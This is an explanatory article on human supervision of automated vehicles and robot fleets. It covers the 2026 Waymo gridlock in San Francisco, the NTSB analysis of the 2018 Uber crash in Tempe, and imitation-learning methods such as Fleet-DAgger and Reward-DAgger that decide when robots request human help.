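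On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in and around San Francisco's Presidio after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The company said in KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) that some cars' batteries died while they were stuck. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks got caught in the same traffic and took three to four hours to remove some of the cars.

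The immediate cause was therefore different. The reports don't mention dark signals or a surge in confirmations, and remote assistants can't recharge an empty battery. A lack of remote help may still have contributed. Many people in the area lost mobile service, and Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help. He also noted that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. But nobody has published evidence that requests queued up that night.

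The cars blocked one another again at one intersection, where a line of robotaxis stood behind a disabled Waymo car instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Fewer requests for confirmation would not have prevented that.

Mayor Lurie responded with a letter to the state's transportation secretary. He wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them in the city, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The city can't set such standards because the CPUC and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles regulate robotaxis. San Francisco had already asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet. That scaling makes sense because when one event causes many cars to request help,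 a larger fleet sends more requests.

Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to run a hotline on which first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. Calls to the hotline also queue when many cars stop at once, because dispatchers make more of them. A company that meets the limit on an average day may miss it by a wide margin in a blackout, so regulators should test the hotline during a simulated emergency. The hotline had already failed on a smaller scale in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

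On 8 July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA noted a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and urgently called on companies to fix it, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026). In November, California banned Waymo from freeways, but for other reasons, including cars that entered a construction closure, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026).

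For Fleet Week in October 2026, the city's transport agency announced that robotaxis would have to stay out of the northern waterfront during the day, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Early withdrawal is easiest for a festival, because the city knows the date months ahead. A blackout or an earthquake comes without warning, so the company has to recognise it from the first few requests.

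## The Uber test car in Tempe and the supervisor who only watches

Unlike Waymo's remote assistants, who wait for a request from a car, the operator of a self-driving test car has to notice trouble without any prompt. She sits in the driver's seat with little to do but watch, and she may have only a second or two to take over when the software makes a serious mistake.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera pointed at the operator.

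### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | |
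| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then expects it to continue along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds no room to steer round, and holds back braking | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
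| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions on an object's type and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever it changed the type. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even for pedestrians it didn't include crossing outside a crosswalk among the likely goals, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had reported meeting jaywalkers.

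### Why the car held back its brakes

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there, so they made the software wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded. If the car could still avoid the collision after the wait, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

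The one-second wait was only part of the problem. Uber also limited the braking force, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the force could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, and the car had 1.2. The recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency, which is enough to estimate what other rules would have done:

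| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, without the one-second wait | 31–35 mph |
| The same maximum force, with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | 22–23 mph |
| The hardest braking the tyres could deliver, at once | Stops a metre or two short |

Real brakes take a moment to respond, so the last row is slightly optimistic. Still, the car could have come close to stopping after its software recognised the danger. Uber's limits prevented that and left the operator to handle the emergency.

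### How one person became the last safeguard

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles an hour.

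Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also rated the system for pedestrians only up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was going slightly faster. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

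Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also had a second person in the passenger seat, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed that person, put a simpler tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. She now sometimes had to look away from the road to do her job properly.

Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation, so the real number of operators who broke the ban was probably higher.

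The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also named Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

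### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge had described this problem 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to notice when the automation fails. That person gets little practice at the task but has to take over when it is most difficult. They also have to keep watching while almost nothing happens, which Bainbridge thought even a highly motivated person couldn't do effectively for more than about half an hour.

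The half-hour figure comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

This decline can't explain much of what happened in Tempe, because the operator's attention didn't gradually fade during the trip. She put her phone in the centre console before the drive, and it began streaming a television show about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

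Automation complacency, which can build up over weeks, fits this case better. People monitor a system less carefully after it has worked well for a long time, and in laboratory studies they miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, a total of about 820 miles.

Better automation can reduce accidents even when it makes operators complacent. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes in 10,000 miles and its operator misses 2% of them. If engineers reduce the mistakes to two and the operator then misses half, she misses one instead of two. But a company that assumes she still catches 98% will expect one missed mistake every 250,000 miles, when the actual rate is one every 10,000.

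Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the computer has raised no alarm. An Uber operator who looked up and saw a shape in the next lane might have taken the car's steady speed as a sign that the car was already accounting for it.

A person who only watches also knows less about the situation than one who is steering, so she needs time to understand it before she can act. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to study how it changes with the degree of automation. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened people's situation awareness and their recovery from failures.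 The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as Uber's car did.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting how people behave in complex systems also apply to these experiments. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that studies of drivers have had mixed results, with some finding a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation. Automation therefore makes inattention more likely but not inevitable.

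### How long it takes to resume control

Take-over time is how long a driver needs to resume control after a request or a hazard. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of it in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers responded sooner on average if the situation was urgent, if they were not using a handheld device or doing a visual task, and if they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. Take-over times were also shorter with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual request or none.

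The situation in Tempe was urgent, but the operator was watching a screen, and the alarm came too late to help. She took almost a second to turn the wheel after looking up.

Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from those outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variable times, so a distracting task probably slows the slowest drivers most.

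The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact, with a clear view under the streetlights. According to the NTSB, the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend.

This limit looks too strict. The NTSB seems to have compared the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop with the time left before impact at full speed, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time at a steady speed. Stopping from 44 miles an hour takes about 21 metres, and the car covered the last 21 metres before impact in just over a second. If the operator had looked up slightly more than a second sooner and braked hard at once, she might have stopped just in time.

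### Negligence or an impossible task

The case for negligence rests on what the operator chose to do. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she had trained for at least three weeks, including on a closed course with moving pedestrian dummies. Yet she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no such activity. Vigilance experiments measure how well people watch when they are trying to, so their results are no excuse for someone who has turned on a television show.

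Uber was relying on hundreds of operators, 254 in Tempe alone, to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened. Each operator could choose to put her phone away, but Uber could be nearly certain that some would not, and it had already caught 18 using theirs. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and that people are "notoriously poor monitors". Uber also gave the operator the wrong idea of how well she was doing. It never reprimanded her, and it gave her a performance award a few months before the crash.

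Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea meant there was no trial, so no jury considered whether Uber had given her a task that people can't do well.

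The evidence supports the charge of negligence, since she could have avoided the crash by following a simple rule. But punishing her does little to prevent the next crash, because Uber's operators already risked dismissal for using a phone and some used one anyway. The case suggests that a company shouldn't make safety depend on every supervisor obeying the rules, particularly when it hardly checks whether they do. It is only weak evidence that attentive supervisors fail, because this one wasn't attentive.

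### Remedies

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed nine months later with several changes, including a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. How much the chime would have helped depends on how soon it sounded. The operator looked down six seconds before impact, so a chime after three seconds would have left her three seconds to respond, while a chime after five would have come as she was looking up anyway.

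The reports to supervisors may matter more than the chime. In the last three minutes, the operator glanced down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. A supervisor who received seven reports in three minutes could have ended the trip. But a camera only measures where operators look, so it can't detect one who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

Uber also brought back the second person, who records events and serves as another lookout. Under the old arrangement, that colleague might have been looking at a laptop when Herzberg stepped into the road. The colleague's presence would probably have helped mainly before then, by discouraging the operator from streaming a television show at work. The NTSB considers the second operator a layer of safety but cites no measurement of how many failures two people catch compared with one.

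Shorter shifts would not have prevented this crash, because the operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Uber used to allow ten hours of driving a day and now limits time in the driver's seat to four hours, with a break after two. Shorter shifts may still help people who are trying to pay attention, though two hours is four times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch effectively.

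A company can also plant test events. Airport security software, for example, adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage, which gives screeners something to find and lets managers measure how often they miss it. Staging a false emergency on a public road would be dangerous, but a test car could show a harmless signal near the edge of the windscreen and record how quickly the operator responds. The finding that drivers take over sooner after an earlier take-over offers some support for this. But those drivers may have expected another take-over within the hour, and the effect could be weaker over weeks of routine shifts.

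The evidence is strongest for automation that brakes without waiting for the operator. It includes the tests of Volvo's system and Uber's simulation of the crash with its own revised software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The revised software keeps an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object, allows for jaywalking, and brakes immediately even if braking can only soften the impact. However, Uber's engineers knew which crash they were simulating, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations.

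More automatic braking could also mean more false alarms. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, and needless hard braking could cause more of these collisions. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Even so, a rear-end collision is usually far less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, so some extra false alarms would be acceptable.

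An automatic brake also helps with the opposite problem of supervisors intervening too early, as novices did in the CSIRO simulations. If the car handles split-second emergencies itself, its operator has less reason to grab the wheel whenever she feels uneasy.

### Safety monitors in 2026

Waymo carries passengers without anyone at the wheel and relies on remote staff instead. Tesla started in Austin with an employee it calls a safety monitor in each robotaxi, and has moved away from this arrangement in stages.

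In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that some Tesla robotaxis in Austin were running without safety monitors in the car. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that the monitors were following in separate cars. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for.

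If the people in the following car were supervising the robotaxi, their task was harder than the one in Tempe. A person in a following car can't reach the robotaxi's brake pedal and may not be able to see a pedestrian in front of it. Latency would also add to the person's reaction time. A following car is better suited to recording mistakes or helping a robotaxi that has already stopped.

Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously by August 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). In early September, the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi without a steering wheel, began carrying passengers there. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*).

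A car without a steering wheel lacks the kind of safeguard that failed in Tempe, a person who can steer away from a pedestrian. That would be an improvement if the software brakes reliably by itself, because engineers could no longer rely on someone who may not be looking to act in an emergency. But if the software misjudges a pedestrian, as Uber's did, even an attentive passenger could do little more than press a stop button, if there is one.

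## Fleet-DAgger and the choice of which robot gets help

The operator in Tempe had to notice danger without a prompt. In a fleet, robots can instead request help, and software can decide which of them gets it. If the robots learn from that help, the decision also affects their later behaviour, because each intervention produces training data. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sets out this problem and proposes a family of algorithms for it.

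In the Fleet-DAgger setting, many robots do the same task in separate places and share one policy. There are far fewer people than robots, and each person can help only one robot at a time, either by teleoperating it or by giving it a "hard reset" (physically freeing a robot that can't continue). The teleoperated actions become training data, and every robot gets the updated policy.

### From DAgger to a fleet

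Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a robot only on demonstrations that people recorded beforehand. Once the robot strays from what they show, one mistake tends to lead to more. If a robot makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, and each mistake spoils the rest of the run, it is off course for an average of about five steps in a 100-step run. In a 200-step run, the average is about 19, nearly four times as many.

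DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by collecting the expert's actions in states that the robot itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published it in 2011. The robot runs its current policy, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each state. The robot then trains on these and all earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. A hospital cart that drifts towards the wall therefore gets examples of how to steer away from it.

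In theory, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this result assumes the policy can achieve low error in the states it visits, and doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data.

Labelling every state is a lot of work. In human-gated versions such as HG-DAgger, the expert supplies actions only when she takes over, but she still has to watch constantly. With 100 robots and ten people, each person would have to watch ten robots, and the Waterloo participants already reported a smaller share of faults with nine robots than with four. Hoque and colleagues therefore let the robots' software signal for help.

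### Return on human effort

Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation by its return on human effort, or ROHE. The version in Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), an account of the research by its lead author, is

ROHE = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

The total reward is the sum of what all the robots achieve, usually one point per completed task. Human time is the number of people helping a robot at each time step, summed over the whole period. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Multiplying by people per robot makes ROHE roughly the reward per robot divided by the helping time per person.

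Suppose 100 robots complete 2,000 tasks while ten people give 50,000 steps of help, or 500 units of 100 steps each. That averages 20 tasks per robot and 50 units of help per person, so ROHE is about 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4.

The formula in the original paper leaves out the scaling and the 1. The scaling doesn't affect comparisons between algorithms that use the same numbers of robots and people, but it can distort ROHE when staffing changes. If a company with ten people hires ten more who never help a robot, the average helping time per person halves and ROHE doubles. Neither version counts the cost of people on standby, which would be most of the cost of preparing for a blackout.

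### How the algorithm assigns people

At each time step, Fleet-DAgger goes through the same procedure:

1. It gives every robot a priority score, based on the robot's state and the current policy.
2. Anyone partway through a hard reset stays until it is finished. Anyone teleoperating a robot stays for at least a set minimum time, so that people don't keep switching back and forth.
3. After that time, a person stays if her robot still has high priority. Otherwise she becomes available.
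4. Each available person goes to the highest-priority robot that nobody is helping.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

Different scoring rules give different algorithms. Hoque and colleagues' own rule, C.U.R., stands for constraint, uncertainty and risk. It puts robots that have stopped and need a reset first, then robots whose uncertainty is above a threshold, then robots that are likely to fail soon. Uncertainty here is the disagreement between several versions of the policy.

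A second neural network estimates the risk of failure. For each task, the researchers trained it on about 20,000 steps of a poor policy's behaviour, which included between 47 and 376 failures depending on the task. Because failures were rare, they sampled the data so that failures made up a quarter of each training batch.

C.U.R. starts with a warm-up period in which stopped robots have a priority of zero and stay idle. An untrained robot would probably fail again soon after a reset, so people instead teleoperate other robots to produce training data. In the simulations, the warm-up lasted 250 to 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task.

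### Five carts and two people

Suppose two people, Kim and Lee, supervise five hospital carts. A reset takes five steps and teleoperation lasts at least three. The threshold is 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, as in two of the simulated tasks.

| Cart | Condition at step 1 | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stopped against a bed | First |
| B | Uncertainty 0.09 | Second |
| C | Uncertainty 0.06 | Third |
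| D | Uncertainty 0.02, risk 0.7 | Fourth |
| E | Uncertainty 0.01, risk 0.2 | None |

Kim starts resetting A and Lee starts driving B. At step 3, D hits a door frame and stops, but neither person can leave yet. At step 4, Lee has driven B for the minimum time and its uncertainty has fallen below the threshold. She goes to D, which has priority over C because it has stopped. Kim finishes with A after step 5 and takes over C, which has waited five steps.

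If a supervisor had driven D for three steps, D might not have needed a five-step reset. C.U.R. ranks uncertain robots above those at risk because the uncertain ones are in situations where the policy has few examples to follow, but in this case that order took longer.

During the warm-up, Kim would drive B and Lee would drive C from the start, while A stayed against the bed. Kim and Lee would produce six steps of training data by the end of step 3, compared with three from Lee alone. But if B and C no longer needed help at step 4, both people would be idle while A and D stood still.

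### A hundred simulated robots

Hoque and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulated tasks with 100 robots and ten supervisors. The tasks were to make a humanoid robot walk, make a four-legged ANYmal robot walk, and turn a cube with a robot hand called AllegroHand. The supervisors were fully trained control programs rather than people. Each algorithm ran three times for 10,000 steps.

Besides C.U.R. and behaviour cloning, the researchers tested random assignment of help and two methods adapted from work with single robots. Fleet-EnsembleDAgger puts the most uncertain robots first. Fleet-ThriftyDAgger combines uncertainty with the estimated chance of failing the task. It needs a defined goal, so the researchers could use it only on the cube task.

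C.U.R. completed the most tasks during training and had the highest ROHE on all three. The paper's figure of "up to 8.8×" higher ROHE is the best case. Hoque and colleagues show the other comparisons as curves without giving numbers, and describe C.U.R.'s advantage as smaller on the cube task.

They do give exact scores for a second test, in which the trained robots worked for another 10,000 steps with people available only for resets. Each score is the number of tasks completed, averaged over the three training runs.

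| Method | Humanoid | ANYmal | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet-ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| Supervisor program driving every robot | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The clearest result is that behaviour cloning failed even with extra demonstrations equal to the average amount of help that C.U.R. used. A lack of expert data therefore doesn't explain the failure, which is good evidence for DAgger's principle of collecting expert actions in the states the robot itself reaches.

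The evidence for C.U.R.'s ranking is weaker. Helping robots at random trained the humanoids almost as well as C.U.R. did and led to 22% more completed cube tasks. C.U.R. was clearly better than random help only for ANYmal, where it tied with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger but needed fewer resets (64 compared with 109). So some of C.U.R.'s advantage during training probably came from getting robots moving again and preventing failures, rather than from better training data.

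Resets can also be a poor use of people's time. On the cube task, C.U.R. led to more resets during training than other methods did. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for the robots to learn in the time available, so a robot would usually drop the cube again after a person put it back.

The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. On the walking tasks, more supervisors led to more completed tasks, but 50 did little better than 25, and ten gave the highest ROHE. A single supervisor did almost nothing but reset robots, because they failed faster than one supervisor could reset them.

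### Four arms and two people

The physical test used four robot arms in two labs about a kilometre apart. Each arm had to push a cube to a target. When an arm requested help, one of two remote people used a keyboard to choose its next push. An arm earned one point for each push that moved the cube closer and five for reaching the target. Each method had three trials of 250 steps per arm.

C.U.R. again had the highest ROHE and the fewest resets, but only by a small margin. ROHE stayed flat throughout, so the robots showed no sign of learning to need less help. Hoque and colleagues attribute this to the short trials, an initial policy that was already fairly good, and inconsistent human choices. When pushing the cube left or up is equally good, people sometimes do one and sometimes the other, so the versions of the policy disagree and the robot requests help even though either action would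 work.

### Supervisors who differ and need time to switch

In their model, Hoque and colleagues assume that all supervisors are equally good and act in the same way. They also assume that supervisors understand a robot's situation perfectly and can switch to another robot without delay.

The assumption about switching conflicts with the experiments on fan-out. In Crandall and colleagues' study, people needed 1.6 seconds longer per interaction when software chose the next robot than when they chose for themselves. A person who needs two steps to understand the situation loses 40% of a minimum-length intervention, which lasts five steps. Anything she does with the controls during those two steps also enters the training data as a correct example.

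People lose time when they switch between robots, and a longer minimum intervention would let them do more useful work per switch. In the simulations, minimums of 20 steps or more lowered the return on human effort (ROHE), but the supervisors were programs that lost no time switching. The best minimum for people is probably longer than the simulations suggest.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023) found in *IIFL* that assuming all supervisors act alike can do more damage. They put an obstacle in the middle of each arm's workspace. When both routes around it were equally long, one supervisor pushed the cube clockwise and the other pushed it anticlockwise. A policy that learns to predict a single action tends to average the two, which sends the cube straight into the obstacle.

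Their alternative network scores many possible actions, so both directions can score well. To measure uncertainty, they train two such networks and compare how each distributes its scores across the actions. The robot probably needs help if the networks give high scores to different directions, but not if both give high scores to the same two.

The experiment compared both kinds of policy with and without teleoperation, in three trials of 150 steps each. The table shows the average number of times the arms reached a target.

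| Policy | People only reset the arms | People also teleoperate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts one action | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Scores many actions | 20.3 | 36.3 |

Changing the network helped more than adding teleoperation did. With teleoperation, changing the network also raised ROHE from 0.13 to 0.71. The new network takes 82 times as long to choose an action, about half a second more, which is fine for pushing blocks but too slow for a car. Datta and colleagues still assume that every supervisor acts nearly optimally. Their method can learn from two people who choose different good routes, but it cannot recognise when one of them is clumsy.

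Supervisors may also differ in what they can fix. A remote operator can't pick up a cable from the floor, for example, so that job has to go to someone on site. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a method that assigns each failure according to operators' skills, past performance and workload.

### How a robot decides when to ask

Fleet-DAgger's ranking depends on the quality of its scores, and much of the later work concerns those scores. The threshold for uncertainty controls how often robots request help. Datta and colleagues set theirs by running 100 simulated robots for 1,000 steps and taking the value that uncertainty exceeded only 1% of the time. On average, one robot would then be above the threshold at any moment, at least until the policy changed. This method matches the number of requests to the staff available, but it doesn't ensure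 that the robots requesting help are the ones that need it. Cai and colleagues later showed this weakness of fixed thresholds in their driving simulator.

Newer methods often use a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Diff-DAgger treats the robot as uncertain when the network is bad at removing noise from the action it proposes. Shen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, applied this signal to a fleet on the AllegroHand task. The robots succeeded more often than with the simpler network used in earlier fleet experiments. Adjusting the threshold for requesting help based on the outcomes of past runs also matched requests better to the limited help available.

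Another approach sets the threshold to limit false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a sample of successful runs. In the method's simplest form, a designer might record the highest warning score in each of 99 successful runs and use the 95th lowest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of triggering a needless request.

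This limit does not cover missed failures, since the sample contains none. It also holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, and they may differ after a change in lighting or an update to the policy. *SAFECAST* (2026) therefore tests whether training a failure detector on deliberately altered conditions makes it more reliable.

If up to 5% of successful runs trigger a needless request for help, a fleet of 100 robots that each complete 20 successful runs an hour would make up to 100 needless requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, these would take up to 50 minutes of a supervisor's time every hour.

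*ARMADA* (2025) connects a failure detector to a group of real robots and sends an idle operator to any robot that triggers a warning. Its developers report more than four times the success rate of earlier shared-control systems and less than half their rate of human intervention. These gains came over several rounds of retraining, so they reflect better robot policies as well as better requests for help.

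### Needless requests and missed failures

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, measured how well several methods decide when a robot should request help. Their own method uses a separate model instead of the policy's uncertainty. The model estimates from the camera images and the written instruction how much of the task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot requests help if this estimate drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or if it stops rising over a longer period, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the policy, the designer doesn't have to recalibrate the threshold after every round of training.

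The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks, with 150 runs each. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot asked for help and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. The best settings reached at least 0.96 on every task, so the rates of missed failures and needless requests averaged 4% or less.

More accurate requests for help come later. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, requests in failed runs came on average about 20% of the way through the time allowed. At 0.95, they came 30% to 45% of the way through. This measure also counts a late request as correct, even if the robot has already done something irreversible.

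Li and colleagues then compared three methods on a real robot arm with four tasks, such as stacking blocks and moving bread from a toaster to a bowl. Before training, the arm succeeded by itself in 39 of 80 runs. After two rounds of training, it succeeded in 51 with Reward-DAgger, 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger. The differences between the methods are small enough to be due to chance.

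Li and colleagues' figures make it possible to work out the number of needless requests, which they don't list. Their version of ROHE, which differs from Hoque's, divides the share of runs that succeed, with help if the robot requests it, by one plus the share of runs with a request. On the bread task, the arm trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded by itself in ten of 20 runs and had a ROHE of 0.526. The only counts that give this value are 20 successes and 18 requests. Only ten runs needed help, so the arm made a needless request in eight of the other ten. Reward-DAgger's ROHE of 0.645 on the same task implies 11 requests, one for each of the 11 runs that needed help.

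The same calculation for all four tasks after the second round gives these totals, with a range where several counts fit:

| Method | Successful runs with a needless request | Failed runs with no request, or one too late to help |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-DAgger | 10–12 of 51 | 2 of 29 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 26–32 of 42 | 8 of 38 |
| Diff-DAgger | 2–10 of 44 | 15–18 of 36 |

These figures are estimates, and one of the published values from before training does not match any possible count, but the differences are large. ThriftyDAgger interrupted most of the good runs, while Diff-DAgger interrupted few and left nearly half of the failures without timely help. A designer could probably change either method's balance between unneeded interruptions and missed failures by changing its threshold.

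Reward-DAgger did best overall, but it made a needless request in about one in five successful runs, well above its error rate in simulation with the best settings. In the example of 100 robots that each complete 20 successful runs an hour, that would be about 400 needless requests an hour, enough to keep more than three people busy.

Reward-DAgger also requests help only after something has gone wrong. Li and colleagues say this makes it less suitable where the risk is high or a failure is hard to undo, and suggest adding a model that predicts the results of an action before the robot takes it. C.U.R.'s estimate of risk serves a similar purpose, but it has to learn from recorded failures, which would be dangerous to collect with a robotaxi.

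## Training robots on corrections that come too late

When supervisors decide when to take over, instead of waiting for the robot to ask, they are often late because they look away, hope the robot will recover, or don't notice a small error until it has grown. In Tempe, a delay of a few seconds contributed to a death. When a robot learns from the correction, a delay also affects later runs, because the recording starts after the mistake the robot most needs to unlearn.

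### Recording only the recovery

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) presents a human-gated version of DAgger designed to suit the way people control machines. The original DAgger switches control at random between the person and the policy, or records the person's actions without carrying them out. A driver whose steering works only some of the time feels as if the wheel lags and may overcorrect.

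With HG-DAgger, the supervisor has full control from the moment she takes over until the robot is back in a safe state. The robot trains on her original demonstrations and on what she did during these recoveries, but not on anything it did before she took over.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method with a real car driving among simulated parked cars. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained by behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider these tests too small to be conclusive. They also warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which the expert can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

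Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe what happens when an expert is slow to correct a robot. If she takes over just before the robot hits a tree, it learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. If it doesn't, it will leave the path again and she will have to step in again.

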